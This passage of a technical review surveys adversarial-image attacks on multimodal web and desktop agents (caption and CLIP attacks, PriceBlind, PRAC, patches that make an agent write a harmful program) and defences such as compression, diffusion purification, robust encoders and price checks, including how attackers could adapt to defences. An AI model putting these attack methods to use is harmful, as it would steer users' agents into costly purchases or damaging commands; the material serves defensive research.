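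The attacker can't aim for one fixed answer either, because the same decision means clicking element 3 on one page and element 5 on another. The altered photo has to work whichever other products appear beside it. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), which introduces the WebMirage attack, treats these changes in page composition as a bigger problem for attackers than geometric changes.

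### Attacking the captioner or the encoder

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (2024), later retitled *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Koh and colleagues built 200 adversarial tasks on VisualWebArena, a benchmark with a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. In each task, the attacker may change each pixel value in one picture by at most 16/256. The attack succeeds if the final result meets the attacker's goal, such as putting the wrong product in the shopping cart.

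Two design choices make these tasks easier to attack than ordinary use. The agent starts on the page that contains the altered picture, and the best agent could complete every task without an attack. That agent completes only 17% of the full benchmark.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two attack goals. In illusioning, which resembles a caption attack, the image makes the agent treat a false claim about the page as true, such as that a planter holds five plants. In goal misdirection, which is closer to a jailbreak, the image makes the agent pursue a different task from the one the user gave it.

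Pictures in a screenshot are often small, so some agents use a second, open model to write a caption for each one. The main model then receives the captions as text along with the screenshot. Wu and colleagues attacked this design in two ways:

- The captioner attack uses the weights of the captioning model, LLaVA, and optimises the picture until LLaVA writes a chosen false caption.
- The CLIP attack uses four CLIP encoders. It moves the picture's embedding towards a false description and away from a true one.

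The CLIP attack needs no gradients from the victim, but it does use some queries. Wu and colleagues saved several versions of each picture, asked VLMs to describe them, and kept the version whose description best matched the intended false description. The table shows success rates for illusioning.

| Victim | Captioner attack, LLaVA captions | CLIP attack, no captions | CLIP attack, victim's own captions |
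|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 21% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 18% | 34% |

The captioner attack has the highest success rates, but it isn't evidence that the image transferred to the victim's own vision. When Wu and colleagues showed the altered images directly to GPT-4V, it described 95% of them accurately and never gave the false caption. As an agent, it relied on LLaVA's captions over its own reading of the images.

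When the four victims wrote their own captions, the captioner attack's success rate fell to 5% or 6% on each. That rate is also a rough baseline for the CLIP attack, because it is how often the attacker's outcome occurs when the image hardly affects the victim.

Removing the captioner blocks the strongest attack, but it can make the agent worse at the user's tasks. Without captions, GPT-4V's success rate on those tasks fell from 82% to 60% and Claude 3 Opus's from 61% to 46%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed (74% to 73%). Having the victim model write its own captions recovered most of the loss but raised the CLIP attack's success rate by 8 to 22 points, probably because the model then examines each image separately, much as a chatbot does.

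In the reported results, goal misdirection worked only through the captioner. It succeeded 57% of the time with GPT-4V but 11% with GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be because OpenAI trained GPT-4o to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. They give no goal-misdirection rates for the CLIP attack. The transferred images therefore changed how agents interpreted their input, but there is no evidence that they gave agents a new task.

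When Wu and colleagues kept the page the same but changed the user's request, adversarial images made on CLIP that had already worked once worked again in 56% to 70% of cases, depending on the model attacked.

### The size of the picture on the page

To find out why the CLIP attack weakened inside a screenshot, Wu and colleagues placed four pictures on a blank page and altered the first one. They asked the model to choose the first picture that matched the false description. They varied the sizes of the picture and the page, and in half the tests they added text about the original picture.

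| Picture size / screenshot size (pixels) | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Without text, the success rate rises steadily with the picture's share of the page. Truthful text lowers the success rate in every row, by 7 to 23 points, which matters because a real shop normally prints a product's name next to its photo. With text present, the 256-pixel picture on the large page succeeded more often than the 128-pixel picture on the small page, although it took up a smaller share, so the number of pixels may matter as well as the share.

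In a separate test, Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4V the finished pictures at several resolutions, and the attack's success rate stayed about the same. However, optimising the picture at 180 pixels worked better than at higher resolutions. They attribute this to overfitting, since a larger picture gives the optimiser more ways to exploit the surrogates. The result also fits the earlier argument that coarse changes survive resizing better than fine ones.

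### Choosing a product in one step

Other studies test only a single decision, in which the agent sees a page of products and selects one. This is easier for an attacker than the tasks in VisualWebArena, where the agent also has to carry out the rest of the goal.

Qian and Kang tested their attack, PriceBlind, on 200 simulated shopping pages modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each page shows an expensive product ($200 to $2,000) and a cheap one ($10 to $50). As in their encoder probe, the attack alters only the expensive product's photo, by at most 8/255, and succeeds if the agent picks that product.

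PriceBlind combines two objectives. The end-to-end objective makes the surrogate VLMs more likely to write the screen coordinates of the expensive product. The encoder objective moves the photo's embedding away from the original and towards the average embedding of 500 cheap household and office items. In the table, the agent Mobile-Agent-v2 runs on Qwen-VL, whose weights the attacker had, and the other victims are commercial models.

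| Condition | Mobile-Agent-v2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered page | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Random noise | 7% | – | – | – |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 32% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Visible pop-up | 45% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| PriceBlind | 82% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

A second open agent, AppAgent, chose the expensive product 79% of the time. The rates on the commercial models depended on using two surrogates, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6. With Qwen-VL alone, those rates were only 9% to 13%.

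An agent that loses track of the prices and guesses between two products will choose the expensive one half the time. If GPT-4o had guessed on 82% of the pages and answered correctly on the rest, its rate would also have been 41%. The results on commercial models could therefore come from confusion, while choosing the expensive product 82% of the time requires the image to steer the agent. Qian and Kang ran the random-noise control only on Mobile-Agent-v2, so it can't show whether confusion explains the commercial models' results.

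Results for an older attack, AdvDiffVLM, support the idea that this test is lenient. In the 2025 retest, the attack almost never made GPT-4o's captions describe the target scene, but Qian and Kang report that it made GPT-4o choose the wrong product 33% of the time.

The attacker in this study also knew more than a merchant normally would, because Qian and Kang optimised each photo on the test screenshot, with the product's position known. They describe this as a stronger assumption than being able to upload a photo. The commercial models answered one question with a pair of coordinates and took no further steps.

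In a preliminary check, PriceBlind's success rate fell from 82% to 52% when the agent received the page's underlying structure as text along with the screenshot. With the text alone, it was 13%. Altered pixels can't affect an agent that receives only text, so that 13% probably reflects ordinary errors or differences between test runs.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, made the choice harder to control. Their mock shop shows five products, and the attacker knows neither the position of the altered photo nor the products around it. The limit is again 8/255. The attack, PRAC, doesn't aim for a particular answer, because the right coordinates change with the position. It increases the share of the model's attention that goes to the altered photo:

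maximise log( A(t, P) / A(t, V) )

Here A(t, P) is output token t's attention to the photo's image tokens, and A(t, V) is its attention to all the image tokens in the screenshot. PRAC averages this over the relevant output tokens and attention heads. If five photos evenly split all the attention to the screenshot, the ratio A(t, P)/A(t, V) would be 0.2 for each photo, and its logarithm would be −1.61. At a ratio of 0.8, the logarithm would be −0.22.

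The next table gives the share of trials in which the agent selected the altered product, averaged over four open models.

| Method | Attacker has the victim's weights | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo | – | 20.7% |
| PRAC | yes | 83.7% |
| End-to-end attack on the model's written reasoning | yes | 61.1% |
| Visible text "Choose this product" | no | 35.5% |
| CLIP attack of Wu and colleagues | no | 19.7% |

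The selection rate for unaltered images is close to one in five only on average, because agents strongly preferred some products and avoided others. PRAC also raised the average selection rate from 11.2% to 50.5% on a mock accommodation site with eight listings.

Nie and colleagues fooled Qwen3-VL with CLIP-based images on 88.3% of pictures, so Seip and Hein's conclusion from the last row of the table, that CLIP embeddings don't transfer to these models, is too broad. Nie and colleagues used twice the budget, matched their images to target pictures as well as captions, and showed each picture alone. The CLIP attack in the shop aimed at a text description, a kind of target that transferred poorly in the AttackVLM experiments. The photo also filled only a small part of the screen, and the attack had to change which product the model preferred, rather than what the photo seemed to show.

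PRAC images made on Qwen3-VL or GLM-4.6V also worked on three models that other developers had fine-tuned from them, with selection rates within 2.6 points of those on the originals. On a fourth, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, the rates fell by 37 to 46 points but stayed above the rate for unaltered photos. Seip and Hein then optimised one photo on three open models together and tried it on GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the rates stayed within a few points of those for unaltered photos. Jailbreak images followed the same pattern, working on near-copies of the attacked model and failing elsewhere.

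The agent's history affects even an attack on a single decision. Seip and Hein normally optimise the photo with the agent's earlier steps, from a blank browser to the product page, in the model's context. When they left those steps out during optimisation, PRAC's selection rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 98.6% to 80.7% in one prompt format and from 86.0% to 60.0% in another.

### Patches that carry a whole command

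Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tried to make an agent write an entire harmful program in one step. They tested agents in the Windows Agent Arena test environment. They altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, in either the desktop background or a social-media post. A screen parser marked the buttons and text on each screenshot, and Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters chose the actions. The attack was end-to-end and used that model's weights.

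The agent shrinks each screenshot before the model receives it, so Aichberger and colleagues approximated this resizing during optimisation. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's output matched the target program exactly. The table shows the results at temperature 0 for a 33-token program that exhausts the computer's memory.

| Patch made for | Tested on | Desktop background | Social-media post |
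|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one screen | The same pair | 100% | 100% |
| One request and one screen | New requests, same screen | 91% | 57% |
| One request and one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100% | 100% |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | The same, with another screen parser | 59% | 62% |

A patch made for one screen did not work on any other, but a patch optimised over 12 screens did. Patches were also less effective when the agent reached them later in a task. Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social-media site, which it reached in one to ten steps. On new screens, the memory program succeeded 67% of the time and a second program, which opens a chosen website, succeeded 42% of the time. Both succeeded 100% of the time when the patch appeared at the first step.

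Aichberger and colleagues found that a patch did not transfer effectively to a model it wasn't made for. Llama 3.2 Vision comes in two sizes, each with and without instruction training. They optimised one patch on three of these four versions, and it succeeded at least 92% of the time on the two whose results they tabulate, even with random sampling. On the fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction training, the patch made the target program only slightly more likely.

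The length of the command helps explain why this patch failed on a closely related model when PRAC mostly did not. The optimisation stops when every token of the target has a probability above 99%. For 33 tokens, the model then has at least a 0.99³³, or about 72%, chance of writing the whole program under random sampling. If the probability of each token fell to 90% on another model, that chance would drop to about 3%. The same fall in probability would affect an attack much less if it only had to make one product the most attractive of five.

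*MIRAGE* (2026), an attack on web agents unrelated to WebMirage, has the same weakness. It uses an open model's weights and a diffusion model to hide a perturbation in a small part of the page. The paper calls the attack's transfer to models without available weights "inherently limited" because hiding the perturbation better makes it transfer less well.

### From written command to real effect

An agent can write the attacker's command without carrying it out. Liu and colleagues measured how many attacks failed before the agent carried out the command. They tested five open models, attacking each with a patch made on that same model. They ran 600 cases in isolated virtual machines, with 15 harmful goals such as deleting a folder or stopping a service. The user's own request was always harmless.

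| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model writes the target text | 84.5% |
| The parser accepts it as the intended action | 47.0% |
| The computer's state changes as the attacker wanted | 20.3% |

Only 43% of the accepted actions had the intended effect. A command can fail because the wrong window is active, the steps happen in the wrong order or the system blocks it. Liu and colleagues describe the target-text measure as offline in part of their paper, so some of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% may come from moving from training screenshots to a running agent.

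These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The patch measured 700 by 500 pixels at a fixed position, and each pixel value could change by up to 32/255. All the harmless requests also required the agent to open a terminal, which was the first step of the attack. An attacker without the victim's weights would succeed less often at the first stage, and some of the remaining attempts would still fail at later stages.

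### Simulated pages and live products

Most of these experiments used pages that the researchers controlled completely. Qian and Kang built mock shops, as did Seip and Hein. Aichberger and colleagues sent their agent to a real social-media site but added the patch to the screenshots afterwards, so the site never processed the patch. A live site might compress or resize an uploaded photo, or show it far down the page. Liu and colleagues came closer to live conditions by publishing one of their two test sites on GitHub Pages, a public hosting service. The other was a local copy of a programming blog platform.

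*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes a case study of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's commercial browser agent. To simulate a dishonest seller, the researchers replaced one product's image with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that its embedding matched that of an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the manipulated product and called it "more premium" than its competitors.

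The case study shows that such an image can influence an agent that people already use, but it is a single demonstration with no success rate. Atlas made a recommendation but did not complete a purchase. The attack aimed to change what the product appeared to be, as caption attacks do. PRAC instead tried to change the agent's preference directly, and it failed on commercial models.

The agent experiments that report transfer rates do not test the strongest caption attacks. The tests by Wu and colleagues predate M-Attack, and neither Qian and Kang nor Seip and Hein include it or O-Attack in their comparisons. A useful experiment would place photos altered by these attacks among ordinary products, run several current commercial agents from the user's request to the checkout, and count how often they order the wrong product. Running the same agents on unaltered photos, and on photos with random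 noise of the same size, would show how many of those errors the attack caused.

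## Which defences reduce the transfer?

Developers can add a defence at each stage of processing an image before it reaches the language model. In published tests, JPEG compression did little against the best attacks, while heavy diffusion purification prevented nearly all of their targeted successes. For a shopping agent, an independent price check worked far better than any change to the image or the encoder.

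Commercial assistants may already resize, compress or filter uploaded images. An "undefended" success rate on GPT-4o therefore includes the effect of any processing OpenAI applies, and the tests measure only the effect of adding a further defence.

### Compression and blurring

JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. It rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a step fixed for that pattern. At quality 75, the standard step for brightness is 8 for the uniform tone and 50 for the finest pattern.

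JPEG removes fine perturbations and leaves coarse ones. M-Attack-V2's perturbations have a typical size of about 11/255. If brightness rises by 11 across a whole block, the amount of uniform tone rises by 88, or 11 rounding steps, so the change survives. If the pixels change independently by about 11 each, the amount of every pattern changes by only about 11. Rounding usually erases this in the finest patterns, where a shift from zero smaller than 25 is rounded back to zero.

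Zhao and colleagues tested this and DiffPure, a purification method explained below, against M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 on 100 image pairs. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of images that conveyed every target keyword.

| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 99% / 40% | 67% / 11% | 97% / 22% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% / 20% | 68% / 9% | 82% / 18% |
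| DiffPure, 25 steps | 72% / 15% | 20% / 4% | 56% / 6% |
| DiffPure, 75 steps | 7% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 8% / 1% |

JPEG compression made no detectable difference to the success rate on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 and lowered it by 15 points on Gemini. On GPT-4o, it halved the share of images that conveyed every keyword, which fits a loss of fine detail. Two earlier attacks, AttackVLM and SSA-CWA, rarely succeeded even without JPEG, though Zhao and colleagues write that earlier attacks degrade substantially under it. M-Attack's success rate fell only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o and from 37% to 34% on Claude 3.7.

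JPEG had more effect on Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), the untargeted attack by Zhang and colleagues. They also tested bit reduction, which rounds colours to fewer levels, and NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations. The last row averages the rates for all eight victim models and differs slightly from some of the published averages.

| Victim | No defence | Bit reduction | JPEG | NRP | DiffPure |
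|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 99.6% | 99.6% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 54.0% |
| LLaVA | 55.4% | 51.2% | 34.2% | 35.8% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3 | 41.2% | 38.6% | 28.3% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Kimi-VL | 33.2% | 28.6% | 23.8% | 26.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Average of eight | 42.0% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 30.8% | 25.8% |

GDA had half of M-Attack-V2's average budget and, in this test, used one surrogate and no random changes to the input. This probably made its perturbations finer and more fragile.

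The remaining attack success rates are hard to interpret because they also count damage done by the defence itself and the judge's errors on ordinary captions. Zhang and colleagues do not report running the same defences on unaltered images, which would have separated these effects from the attack.

Qian and Kang measured how defences affect a shopping agent's accuracy in ordinary use. Their PriceBlind images steered the undefended agent towards the expensive product 82% of the time. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered that rate to 72%, and the agent's accuracy without an attack fell from 96% to 94%. A slight Gaussian blur lowered the attack's success rate to 68% and the accuracy to 92%.

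That blur has a standard deviation of one pixel and shrinks independent pixel changes to about 28% of their size. The attack lost only 14 points, so most of its effect must have come from coarser changes. PriceBlind also resizes and pads the image at random during optimisation, which favours perturbations that survive such processing.

None of these three teams tested resizing as a separate defence. By the earlier calculation, it would also weaken fine changes more than coarse ones.

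### Purification

Diffusion purification adds noise to drown the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, write the first stage as

x(t) = √α(t) · x_adv + √(1 − α(t)) · n

where x_adv is the adversarial image, n is random noise and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The denoiser has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to restore the picture without the perturbation.

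M-Attack-V2 often survived 25 steps of noise but almost never 75. On the 1,000-step schedule that many diffusion models use, 25 steps add noise of about 12/255 relative to the picture, and 75 steps add about 32/255. If Zhao and colleagues used this schedule, the noise at 25 steps matched the typical size of the attack's perturbation and the noise at 75 steps was about three times as strong, which would explain the difference.

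Zhao and colleagues say the heavier setting comes close to regenerating the image. The denoiser may therefore also change small print, a face or a number on a receipt. The paper doesn't report accuracy on clean images after purification, so the test doesn't show whether an assistant would still work properly on them.

Purification also slows down every request. Fu and colleagues try to limit this with DiffCAP, which adds noise in small increments and compares the image's embedding before and after each one. It stops when the similarity passes a threshold, so it adds less noise to images that need less. They report that DiffCAP beat earlier defences at captioning and question answering on three VLMs, with a shorter diffusion time.

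They also prove that noise restores the correct label if its standard deviation is at least

σ = 2‖δ‖₂ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct label and the most likely wrong label when the same noise is added to the clean image, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

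The guarantee doesn't cover attacks at 16/255. M-Attack-V2 typically changes each of the 150,528 pixel values by 0.044, which gives a total change of length about 17. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, covering a change of that length would take noise with a standard deviation of about 13, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. No classifier could be 90% sure of its answer under that much noise, so the case for purification rests on experiments.

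*CoDefend* (2025) adds a defensive text prompt and instead trains the denoiser on pairs of adversarial and original images, so it learns what perturbations look like. This training may help it remove familiar perturbations with less damage to the picture, but it could miss new attacks.

### Adversarially trained encoders

A developer can also make the encoder itself less sensitive. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, a way to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on adversarial images without labels. It minimises, on average over the training pictures x,

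max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the copy in training. For each picture, an inner search finds the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest, and the training step pulls the embedding back to where the original encoder put it. The goal is the old embedding, so a VLM can adopt the new encoder and keep its connector and language model.

*Robust CLIP* reports that FARE made LLaVA robust against imperceptible targeted attacks. FARE also preserved CLIP's ordinary performance much better than an earlier method that fine-tuned on ImageNet labels.

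In the earlier example, two neighbouring pixel values always match in ordinary photographs, so the vulnerable encoder could be made resistant without performing any worse. But neighbouring pixels in real pictures differ, for example in small lettering. An encoder that does not respond to these differences resists the attack but reads small lettering less well.

In the shopping test by Qian and Kang, the Robust CLIP encoder lowered PriceBlind's success rate from 82% to 58%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 96% to 93%. AdPO, which trains for robustness through preference optimisation, lowered the success rate to 53%, with 95% accuracy without an attack. Qian and Kang suggest that robust training protects against large arbitrary shifts but not against a shift towards ordinary cheap products. But FARE, the method used to train Robust CLIP, searches for perturbations without a preferred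 direction, so it should protect against both. The attack's perturbations, which were limited to 8/255, may instead have been larger than those used in training.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested whether untargeted adversarial images made on one version of LLaVA transfer to others with the same language model but different vision encoders, using captioning and question-answering tasks. Images transferred well among the versions with CLIP-based encoders and between two versions with large, adversarially trained encoders, but poorly between the two groups. The shared language model didn't help images transfer between the groups, which supports the view that the encoder determines transfer.

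This is the best evidence here that a robust encoder can resist adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP. The experiment compared robust encoders, so the CLIP-based group probably included versions of CLIP fine-tuned the way FARE does it. If so, encoders fine-tuned from the same model share weaknesses, and a separately trained encoder has different ones.

Training a vision encoder separately on adversarial images has to be done at large scale to be useful. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a linear map from the features of encoders trained this way to CLIP's embedding space, then tested how well the mapped features could classify images by comparison with text. Encoders pre-trained on web-scale image-text pairs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet kept strong CLIP-like ability. Encoders trained only on ImageNet did much worse and also gave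 multimodal models less robustness.

The large version takes a lot of compute because the attack runs inside the training loop. With three attack steps per batch, each update needs about four forward and backward passes instead of one. Without any shortcuts, that would raise the training compute for CLIP ViT-g/14 from 109,000 GPU-hours to about 436,000.

### Unusual features as protection

A vendor might also reduce transfer by using an encoder that differs from every public one, even if it isn't robust. GDA's success rate on LLaVA fell as the surrogate became less like LLaVA's own encoder, from 55.4% with the matching CLIP ViT-L/14 to 36.6% with CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2.

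Keeping the encoder private protects a model only while the attacker has no similar encoder. Using an ensemble of surrogates makes it more likely that one of them resembles the victim's encoder, as the results with mixed encoders on GPT-6 suggest. Anyone who obtains the private encoder could attack it directly.

This defence could also be expensive to build. If the slow learning of the VLM with DINOv3 is typical, a vendor that stops using language-aligned encoders such as SigLIP would have to do its own large-scale training to recover the lost alignment.

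### Detection and cross-checks

A detector flags suspicious images instead of repairing them, and it must rarely flag honest users' images. Volunteers looking for M-Attack-V2's adversarial images at 16/255 caught 42% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of clean images. If a detector did as well on a million uploads, 100 of them adversarial, it would catch 42 attacks and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

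In another test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of AnyAttack's images and 54% of SSA-CWA's, but 30% of M-Attack's and 32% of M-Attack-V2's, the two attacks that fool models most often.

In DiffCAP, Fu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing how far added noise shifts the embeddings of clean and adversarial images, and they pick the noise level at which the two groups become indistinguishable. They use this shift only to decide how much noise to add, but a developer could also use it to flag an image as possibly adversarial.

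Comparing random crops looks less promising against M-Attack, which optimises every crop to resemble the target. Small crops from the corners might still give different results from the rest, because the perturbation concentrates near the centre.

A second model could also check the first one's description. Zhang and colleagues measured how often four commercial models agreed on whether a caption fitted a picture. On 100 examples, pairs of models agreed 84% to 98% of the time, averaging about 90%. The pictures were unaltered, although some of the captions came from attacks. Pairs of models therefore disagreed about 10% of the time even without adversarial images, and each disagreement could cause a false alarm.

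The *Robust-LLaVA* results suggest comparing the outputs of a CLIP-based model with those of a model that has a separately trained robust encoder. If an adversarial image made on CLIP misleads only the first model, their disagreement is a warning sign. The developer would have to run both encoders on every image.

### Checks before an agent acts

An agent can check facts that lie outside the attacker's picture. In the Verify-then-Act defence that Qian and Kang tested, separate software confirms the critical constraint, such as the lowest price, before the model may act. This lowered how often the agent chose the expensive product from 82% to 12%, and adding the Robust CLIP encoder lowered it to 9%.

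Accuracy without an attack fell from 96% to 88%, or to 87% with both defences, so the agent failed three times as many ordinary tasks. If every failure were equally costly, the check alone would pay off only when more than about 10% of pages contained an attack:

4% × (1 − p) + 82% × p = 12%, which gives p ≈ 10%

However, failures are rarely equally harmful. A declined purchase harms the user less than paying ten times the price for a product, which favours using the check even when attacks are rare.

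Qian and Kang ran these tests on images optimised with the victim model's own weights, which is a stronger attack than a transferred one. They didn't repeat the tests on GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude. They advise developers to combine several encoders and to send cases where visual and textual evidence conflict to a person, but they didn't test either measure.

### Attackers who know the defence

Zhao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Qian and Kang all applied their defences to images made without regard to them. They report no attack that took the defence into account, so their results show how the defences handle an unprepared attacker. An attacker who expects a processing step g can include it in the objective:

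maximise the average over g of cos( f(g(x_s + δ)), f(x_t) )

M-Attack already includes cropping and resizing in its optimisation, and the Windows agent attack described earlier did the same for the agent's shrinking of screenshots. JPEG's rounding step has no useful gradient, but the attacker can compress the image in the forward pass and ignore the rounding in the backward pass.

Purification takes more computation to attack. If each of the 25 denoising steps takes one pass through the diffusion model, a 300-step attack needs 7,500 passes per image, and averaging over the random noise adds more. Fu and colleagues note that earlier purifiers did badly against attackers who knew about them. They attribute this mainly to weaker generative models and see diffusion models as a promising remedy.

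In *Robust-LLaVA*, the attacker made images on a robust encoder, and they transferred well to the other robust encoder of the same family. A vendor that deploys a public robust encoder therefore also gives attackers a good surrogate, although they may need larger perturbations.

The price check is harder to get around. A seller controls the product photo, but the price appears elsewhere on the page, so changing the photo's pixels can't alter the price the checking software reads. Qian and Kang point out that an attacker could target the text-recognition software instead. That would require control over the part of the page that shows the price, or a shop that puts prices inside its photos.
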